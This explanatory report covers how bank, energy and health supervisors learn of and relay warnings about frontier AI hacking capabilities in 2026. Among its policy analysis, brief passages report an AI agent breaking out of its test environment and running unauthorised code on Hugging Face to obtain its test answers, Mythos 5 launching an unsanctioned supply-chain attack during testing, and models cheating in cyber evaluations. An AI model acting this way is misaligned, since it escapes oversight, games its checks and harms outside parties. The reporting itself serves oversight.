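# Sector regulators as a channel for warnings about frontier AI capabilities

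## What a capability warning is and who supervises whom

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws first. Anthropic warned in its announcement of the restricted programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Within days, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks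 to discuss the model, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*.

The officials had a capability warning, a notice that a frontier model can now do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has yet misused it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The officials had no attack to report, and nobody could safely give the details of most of the flaws. Capability warnings matter most to organisations that cannot change their computer systems quickly. A bank may run its payments on decades-old code, and a hospital cannot switch off a ward's equipment on a weekday afternoon to install an update.

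Banks, utilities and hospitals already answer to public authorities, so those authorities are an obvious channel for warnings about frontier AI capabilities. A supervisor is an authority that oversees named firms in one sector and can examine them. "Regulator" is a broader term that also covers bodies that only write or enforce rules.

### Capability warnings and other notices

Security teams receive official and semi-official notices every day, and most of them are much more specific than a capability warning.

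A vulnerability notice names a flaw in a product. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, and they fixed it. A firm that receives a notice about this flaw checks whether it runs OpenBSD and, if so, installs the patch.

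A threat advisory identifies an attacker. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies described how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators. Advisories often list indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as file signatures or network addresses, that a firm can search for in its own records.

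An incident report describes what happened to somebody. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the agent was trying to get the answers to its own test.

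OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, distinguished a past incident from a capability warning. It listed the Hugging Face incident, which was over by then, and "separately" warned of preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not yet released to the public, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's internal risk framework.

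A firm that receives a capability warning has to prepare for more flaws and a shorter remediation window, the time between a flaw's discovery and its likely exploitation. It has no patch to install and no trace of an attack to look for, so it must either fix flaws faster or improve its operational resilience, the ability to keep critical services running through a break-in. Some of the warning's vagueness is deliberate. Crisanto and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so naming them would have helped attackers. For many of these flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew, and withheld the details until a fix exists.

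Capability warnings are also easier to dispute than the other notices, because the first party to give one is often selling the model. Alex Stamos, a security expert at the startup Corridor, called Anthropic's framing a "marketing schtick", American Banker reported. The security firm Aisle gave the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models whose weights anyone can download, and these produced much of the same analysis. But analyzing a known flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for one, so Aisle's result does not show that the cheap models could have found the flaws themselves. If cheap models can do even part of the work, firms have reason to act quickly.

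### From the test to the firm

Between the discovery of a capability and any change inside a bank or hospital there are five steps.

1. Someone measures the capability. Usually the developer does this first. Outside evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, may test the model before or after its release.
2. The supervisor learns of it, from the developer, from another part of government or from the press. The magazine Fortune wrote about Mythos less than two weeks before the official announcement, according to SecurityWeek.
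3. The supervisor decides what it may say. Unpatched flaws, a developer's confidential test results and secret intelligence all narrow the choice.
4. The message reaches firms, by letter, meeting or alert, or through an information-sharing centre, a member organisation in which the firms of one sector exchange threat information.
5. Firms act, and someone checks that they have.

The steps do not always come in this order. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so a firm can know of a capability before its supervisor does. In Europe, the supervisors were behind. Some European regulators complained of being uninformed because most of them had been unable to test the model, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking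 Authority, described his agency's response as "a process that is starting", while JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley and BNY were already working with the model.

A warning that arrives still does no good unless someone acts on it. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber security agency had classed as critical, down from 38% the year before. Those were specific flaws with specific remedies, so they were easier to act on than a general warning would be.

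### The authorities in each sector

The table names the main bodies but leaves out many smaller ones, especially in the EU, where national authorities do most of the supervision.

| Sector | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for banks; state authorities for insurers; Treasury for sector security | Bank of England, including its Prudential Regulation Authority; Financial Conduct Authority | European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks; national authorities, such as Germany's BaFin, for most others |
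| Energy | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and North American Electric Reliability Corporation for the high-voltage grid; state commissions for local networks; Department of Energy for sector security | Ofgem; Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | National authorities under the NIS2 cyber security directive |
| Health | Department of Health and Human Services, through several agencies; state licensing bodies | Department of Health and Social Care; NHS England; separate regulators for care quality and medical devices | National authorities under NIS2; separate authorities for medical devices |

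In the American column, "sector security" means the role of a sector risk management agency, the federal department responsible for the security of one critical sector. The department mostly coordinates, and the role does not make it a supervisor. Treasury can call a meeting of bank chiefs, but the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies examine the banks.

Bank examiners set finance apart from other sectors. Teams of them supervise the largest American banks all year round, and the European Central Bank keeps a joint team with national authorities for each big bank it oversees. These teams know whom to call about an ageing payments system and can follow up a month later.

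In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. These standards cover large generators and long-distance transmission. State regulators oversee most of the local wires that reach a hospital or a bank branch, so the federal standards do not cover much of the equipment an attacker might target.

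Many agencies oversee health care, each with narrow powers. In the United States, one office regulates the privacy and security of a hospital's patient records, and another agency sets the conditions for receiving public insurance money. A third regulates the hospital's infusion pumps, mainly through their manufacturers. None of them has a permanent team that knows the hospital's network. In England, the state also pays for and largely runs the hospitals, so central government has more ways to press them than an American department does.

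These differences matter when a warning contains no patch. An examiner can discuss "prepare for faster attacks" with a bank over several months. An agency that can act only on a breach of patient data or an unsafe device has much less basis for raising it.

### Why use sector authorities at all

Developers know the most about a model and know it earliest, but they can directly reach only some of the organisations that need warnings. Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations and added roughly 150 on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations" will need the most advanced cyber tools. No developer has a list of these organisations or can require a hospital to read a warning.

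National cyber agencies can address everybody, and they have the technical staff to judge what a model can do. On 22 June the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged leaders to expose fewer systems to attack and to patch faster. Such statements are advice, and the agencies do not usually inspect a bank afterwards to check whether it followed them.

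A sector authority has contact details for the firms in its sector and knows which services must not fail. It may also have the legal power to ask for proof. BaFin's president, for example, has announced a new division for short, targeted IT inspections, which Crisanto and colleagues count among the responses to Mythos Preview. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) points out that when many institutions share the same code or supplier, the one that finds and discloses a flaw gets only a small part of the benefit, so each will search less than is best for the sector as a whole. The paper treats this as a reason for coordinated scanning and information-sharing. A body that sees the whole sector is well placed to organise both.

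The case has weak points. Much of the software that banks depend on comes from cloud and technology companies that bank supervisors have not traditionally overseen, although the EU has given its financial authorities some power over key IT suppliers. Supervisors also employ few people who can judge a frontier model, and Crisanto and colleagues call for more investment in that expertise. Firms outside the US can also lose access to a model they rely on because of a decision in another country, such as the one Washington made in June 2026. Australia's prudential regulator now lists this problem, under the name "sovereign access", among the risks of frontier AI.

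### The models behind the warnings

The 2026 warnings followed a quick series of releases from two companies. The dates up to July come mainly from Crisanto and colleagues' timeline.

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 23 April: OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) the company rated its cyber capability "High", short of "Critical", and described stricter filters against misuse.
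- 7 May: OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version more willing to do legitimate security work, to selected defenders of critical infrastructure.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are one underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. On 12 June a US export control directive led the company to suspend access. The government lifted the control on 1 July.
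- 26 June: OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners.
- Early August: OpenAI paused some work on Astra because of its cyber abilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).
- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had confirmed the "Critical" rating, its first. A model earns that rating if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it at every stage.

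Only nine weeks passed between the restricted Mythos Preview and Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards. OpenAI released a comparable model to the public even sooner. Aldasoro and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks. It had been on public sale for a week when Australia's prudential regulator wrote to its industry on 30 April. The UK's financial authorities published their joint statement on 15 May.

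More capable models have followed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the new Mythos was better at finding flaws. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it had improved at coding and cyber work, and on one test of professional tasks it beat its September predecessor at less than a third of the cost.

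## How supervisors find out what a new model can do

No law in the United States, Britain or the EU required Anthropic to tell a bank supervisor about Mythos Preview before announcing it, so supervisors depended on whoever chose to tell them, whether the developer, a government tester, a bank already using the model or a newspaper. British officials had colleagues who had tested the model, but the European Central Bank (ECB) was still gathering information a week after the announcement.

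### Briefings from the developer

A private briefing from the developer can be a supervisor's first source of information about a new model. The developer can describe unpublished results and discuss, in general terms, flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It also chooses whom to brief and what to leave out.

Companies and supervisors rarely publish such briefings, so most of the dates for April 2026 come from news reports. A supervisor may have heard before reporters did.

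Britain has the most complete public record. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to Mythos to stress-test it, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. The Bank of England's risk chief, Duncan Mackinnon, was to chair a meeting about the model the following week with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). By 12 April the regulators were already in urgent talks with the NCSC and leading financial firms, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

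In the United States, Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs within days of the announcement. It is less clear who had briefed the two officials, and when. The Federal Reserve was still finding out about the model three weeks later, when its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said in a speech on 1 May that the Fed would go on considering its approach "as we learn more about this tool" (quoted in Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

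Supervisors in continental Europe had less information. Reuters' *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported on 15 April that ECB supervisors were still collecting information and planned to warn bankers through their regular contacts with bank staff. A day later, an official of the German Banking Association said the association was consulting its members' cyber experts, the finance ministry and other authorities, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026).

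The widest briefing was reported only on 18 May, when Reuters, citing the Financial Times, said that Anthropic was going to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the G20 countries. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the board and is also Governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing. He had publicly raised his worry about Mythos more than a month earlier, in a speech at Columbia University on 15 April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. Few supervisors are better placed than Bailey to get such a meeting, and an insurance commissioner in a small American state has much less reason to expect one.

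### What developers publish

For each new model, developers usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards. Anyone can read it, so a supervisor in Madrid or Wellington learns as much from it as one in Washington. But it normally comes out with the model, so it gives them no advance warning, and the developer chooses which tests to run.

A system card can go out of date without any new release. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model). This version did markedly better, and AISI warned in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". By mid-May, even a supervisor who had read the April documents carefully would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

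Scores also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. To compare models over time, AISI limits each attempt at its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). AISI says scores under this limit understate what the models can do. On longer tests it allows 100 million tokens, and it expects that a higher limit would raise scores further. An attacker who can pay for more computing may therefore get more out of a model than the published score suggests.

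### Independent tests

Supervisors need someone other than the seller to check the seller's figures. AISI has done the most visible work of this kind. It uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks the model must attack from one end to the other.

| Test | What the model must do | Results |
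|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | Exploit one weakness at a time, at specialist level | Mythos Preview 68.6%; GPT-5.5 71.4% |
| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with the newer version; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Disrupt a simulated power plant in 7 large steps, about 15 hours' work | Mythos Preview none, then 3 of 10 with the newer version; GPT-5.5 none |
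| Zero Energy | Break into a hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

The two percentages come from Crisanto and colleagues, who took them from AISI's report on GPT-5.5. They are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because AISI's score for Mythos Preview alone changed by more than the gap between them. AISI's first report on that model, on 13 April, gave it 73% on expert tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at this level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

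The ranges are better evidence about real attacks, because an intruder has to find a way from one machine to the next, steal passwords and keep going for hours. In the April test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but AISI did not treat this as proof that power plants were safe, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never properly reached the industrial controls. The newer version finished Cooling Tower a few weeks later.

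These were easy targets. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. No security team was watching, the networks lacked common defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The tests therefore came close to showing that the model could attack an organisation with weak defences, such as a rural hospital, but left open whether it could attack a large bank with a round-the-clock security team.

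Another test compared models on a narrower skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 real flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, and Opus 4.6, released in February, on 15. Mythos Preview still failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws, but a supervisor who had formed a view of AI hacking in February would have had to discard it in April.

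AISI also estimates how long a cyber task a model can finish reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too short to measure its limit.

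So AISI built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The work took five months and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path, and it followed many of the practices that security teams recommend. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra had medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

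AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. Again, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Even so, the April caveat about weak networks has lost much of its force, though a network with people defending it remains untested.

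According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, only days before OpenAI released it. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after the release, when GPT-6 Astra had been on public sale for almost three months. Unless AISI tells supervisors privately, they read the results after criminals can buy the model.

Some of AISI's work does reach supervisors. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that Mythos was "no longer the only model of its kind" and cited AISI's GPT-5.5 test. The committee's list of *Correspondence from Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026) includes a letter dated 9 July, about ten weeks after that test. AISI also passes its findings to the NCSC, which advises businesses. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill. It describes its work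 with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration, and a company that fell out with it could stop sending models.

Testing has its own hazards. AISI reports that in one exercise, which put seven models through 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. Its blog identifies the episode as an unsanctioned attack by Mythos 5 on the software supply chain, meaning code that other people's systems rely on. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look more skilled than it is, so somebody has to read the logs before a supervisor relies on the score.

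The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kutler and Weldon write that by early July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models to it, and the government was pressing Meta to do the same. In July, the center tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI and found it behind the leading American models on cyber skills.

### Cyber agencies, firms and incidents

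National cyber agencies turn test results into advice. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC put out its own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). British financial supervisors can hear from the NCSC without waiting for such posts, because both sit on the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which Mackinnon was to convene in April.

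The agencies' message has not always been easy to act on, and a supervisor who waited for attacks before acting on the April warning would have waited seven months. In September Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued that AI favoured attackers, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that nobody had yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of software patches. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), though officials still saw no matching increase in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, although the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked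 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Supervised firms with early access may know more than any agency about how a new model could affect their sector. An examiner at JPMorganChase could ask what Mythos Preview had found in the bank's systems, but rules on confidential supervisory information would generally stop the examiner from repeating the answer to other banks. Australia's prudential regulator has instead encouraged organisations with early access to share defensive lessons with their peers, Crisanto and colleagues report.

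Supervisors can learn little about a model from banks that don't have it. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, acknowledged that banks in the euro area had no access to Mythos, according to the Italian news site Startmag. The ECB could use its regular talks with bank staff to deliver a warning, but not to learn much about the model. Technology suppliers held much of that knowledge. The internet company Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's launch partners, found around 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, about 400 of them serious. But a bank supervisor is far less able to get Cloudflare's attention than a bank's.

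Incidents give supervisors the strongest evidence of what a model can do, but that evidence arrives last. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues report that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Claude sometimes refused, but the attacker found ways around the refusals. The attack did not require a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and ordinary measures such as patching and changing passwords could have closed many of the security gaps.

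Developers can see some misuse before victims do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It classed 33% of the actors as medium or high risk in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Supervisors have no comparable view. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred, but a bank that has just lost its payments system may not know whether a person or an AI agent broke in.

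Newspapers supply some of the missing information, and they may be the first source for supervisors who are not briefed directly. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that Politico published a nearly identical draft of the US executive order on AI on 22 May, eleven days before President Trump signed it. A supervisor can use a press report to decide whom to call, but it is a poor basis for a letter to every bank in the country, especially when its only source is one anonymous official.

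### What the law makes developers disclose

Legislators have begun to require some disclosure, mostly to general AI or emergency authorities.

| Route | Who receives the information | What they receive | Duty to tell a sector supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | None |
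| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use; a public report with each new model | None; the office may pass incident reports to other agencies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents within 72 hours | None expressly, though the department is itself a supervisor |
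| EU AI Act | The European Commission and its AI Office | Notice that a model has crossed a computing threshold, within two weeks; serious incidents "without undue delay" | None for the AI Office; developers also report incidents to national authorities "as appropriate" |

The American order comes closest to early warning. According to Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access in the 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before the public release. Under such a scheme, officials could have had access to Mythos Preview before JPMorganChase did.

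Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. The order also provides no route for test results to reach bank examiners. The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and Sidley mentions no sharing with supervisors. Finance has one advantage, because the Treasury helps to run both the testing process and the clearing house for software flaws that the same order set up. The Departments of Energy and of Health and Human Services, which have the equivalent role for the grid and for hospitals, are not among the agencies designing the test. Even the Treasury may struggle to use what it learns, because a supervisor cannot put a classified score in a letter to 4,000 banks.

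California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with catastrophic risk, which it defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A "critical safety incident" usually involves physical harm or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A new ability to find software flaws is not a critical safety incident. If the developer judges that the ability contributes to a catastrophic risk, it should appear in the developer's public report, which a bank supervisor can read.

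New York's arrangement is more promising for banks, almost by accident. The Department of Financial Services supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, and has already issued guidance on how firms should respond to a heightened cyber threat, including one caused by new frontier models. From January the same department will receive AI developers' incident reports, so the officials who handle those reports and the officials who supervise banks will at least report to the same head. But the reports again concern incidents, and a developer can announce a powerful new model without having had an incident.

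The EU's AI Act covers more of a model's life. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the EU market. A restricted preview for a few mostly American companies may fall outside this reporting duty, which would help to explain why European supervisors knew so little in April. Under the Act, national authorities that oversee banks' use of AI systems should tell the ECB about anything relevant to its work. But this applies to AI that banks use, and the AI Office has no matching duty to pass on what it learns about a frontier model.

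### Who could test the model

A supervisor can check a developer's claims about a model if it or its banks can test the model. In April 2026, few supervisors outside the United States could do so. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, called on 21 April for "all relevant institutions" to have access to Mythos so that competition would not suffer. According to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, the ECB's Elderson told banks that lack of access did not excuse slow patching. He had a point, because a bank can fix its known flaws without Mythos, although it cannot find out which unknown flaws Mythos would find first.

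Britain's government institute, AISI, had tested Mythos Preview, but the country's banks still could not use the model at the end of May, more than seven weeks after its announcement. According to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*, Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to let them try it and that the delay seemed to lie with the US administration. Seven weeks is a large part of the head start that defenders can expect, since AISI later estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that freely downloadable models trailed the leaders by only four to seven months.

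On 2 June Anthropic extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan. Crisanto and colleagues name several recipients, including the payments network Swift, the New York Stock Exchange and the EU's cyber security agency, but no central bank.

Ten days later, on 12 June, a US export directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried that users could get round the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it to find software flaws. Crisanto and colleagues say the directive cut off users outside the US or without US citizenship, but Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Kutler and Weldon that it had to disable both models "for all our customers" to comply. Older models, which would include Mythos Preview, stayed available.

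US organisations regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks and infrastructure operators, use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then foreign supervisors had seen that a bank could build its defences on a model and lose access to it overnight. Figueiredo (2026) observed in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* that British regulators sharpened their public warnings about AI after the episode.

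US banks also complained of being excluded. Bowman said in her May speech that "banks of all sizes" had raised concerns about access to Mythos. A community bank usually buys its core software from a supplier and has few security staff, so even with access it might not have known what to do with the results. Under the June order, CISA was to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools and, "where appropriate", the frontier models themselves.

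## Letters, circulars and meetings from financial supervisors

A financial supervisor that learns what a new model can do still has to tell the firms it oversees. In 2026 supervisors did this mainly through supervisory letters, but also in meetings, speeches and emails. Supervisors use these letters to set out what they expect of firms, usually under existing rules. Some call them circulars, bulletins or guidance.

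### How a supervisory letter works

On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 banks the ECB supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the banks they might have to revisit their IT investment, staffing and risk limits, which are matters for a chief executive and a board.

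Other authorities wrote to less senior executives. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed technology, security and risk chiefs. The New York Department of Financial Services addressed its advisory to chief information security officers. A security chief will understand a warning about software flaws at once, but may not control the budget for acting on it. Australia's markets and conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), addressed this problem by asking firms to present its letter to their boards and risk committees (ASIC, 2026).

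Supervisors tie their letters to rules that firms must already follow, because a letter does not make law. Buch relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT risk in financial firms. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) cited its supervisory manual and its framework for assessing banks' cyber defences. OSFI's bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went furthest, matching each group of recommendations to numbered principles in OSFI's guidelines on cyber risk, resilience and suppliers.

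The letter gets its force from its link to an existing rule. Ignoring the letter does not in itself break a rule, but an examiner can ask whether a firm that changed nothing still complies with the existing one. New York's cybersecurity regulation, for example, requires firms to carry out risk assessments. Once the state's Department of Financial Services has told firms that frontier AI changes the risk, a firm whose assessment never mentions AI has to explain the omission. In *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask about this, as well as how quickly firms patch and whether they have tested their backups.

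Most of the 2026 letters did not require a reply, but the ECB's required each bank to send an action plan by 31 October to its Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national officials. Banks had to list concrete measures and specify who was responsible for each, with what resources and by when. The team would then discuss the plan with the bank and monitor progress. The ECB also promised to compare all the plans and tell the banks what it found.

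In return, Buch moved the deadline for an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. Answering a supervisor's questions about IT often takes time from the staff who would otherwise be fixing it.

The consequences for a firm that does nothing vary by jurisdiction. Buch did not threaten a penalty, though the ECB can order a bank to correct a weakness, raise its capital requirement or fine it. In its letter to industry of 30 April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) promised "stronger supervisory action" and said it would, "where appropriate, pursue enforcement" against firms that fail to manage AI risks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department in New York has a record of following its guidance with targeted enforcement. Some of the department's recommendations also go beyond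 the minimum controls in its regulation, so a firm may have to justify leaving out a measure that the regulation does not require.

ASIC could point to a court order from earlier in the year that required the bond broker FIIG Securities to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures. According to *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), ASIC won that penalty under the general duties that come with a financial services licence. It would therefore not need a rule about AI to bring the next case.

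### From a speech to a deadline

The table ranks the forms that supervisors used by how hard each one makes it for a firm to do nothing.

| Form | Example in 2026 | What it demands of a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, 1 May | Nothing |
| Closed meeting | US Treasury and Federal Reserve, 7 April | Attendance; no published follow-up |
| Private email | OSFI, 29 April | Attention from named executives |
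| Bulletin, statement or guidance | UK authorities, 15 May; New York, 21 May | A check against existing rules, which examiners may repeat |
| Open letter | ASIC, 8 May | Discussion by the board |
| Letter or circular to supervised firms | APRA, 30 April; HKMA, 2 June | A review of defences, with the supervisor's powers in the background |
| Letter with a deadline | ECB, 7 July | A written plan, then talks with the supervisor |

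The ranking is rough. A local insurer probably worries more about New York's guidance than about a sterner letter from an authority that seldom punishes anyone. A closed meeting may be the most memorable warning for the people who attend, and it ranks low only because it leaves no record to check a firm against.

Bessent and Powell held the Washington meeting at the Treasury on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend, though his bank was the one with access to the model. The officials could act so quickly partly because Anthropic had briefed senior members of the government before the release, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's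 *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Neither the Treasury nor the Fed published what Bessent and Powell told the bankers. White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed only that they "went through the cyber risks". Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrels with Anthropic.

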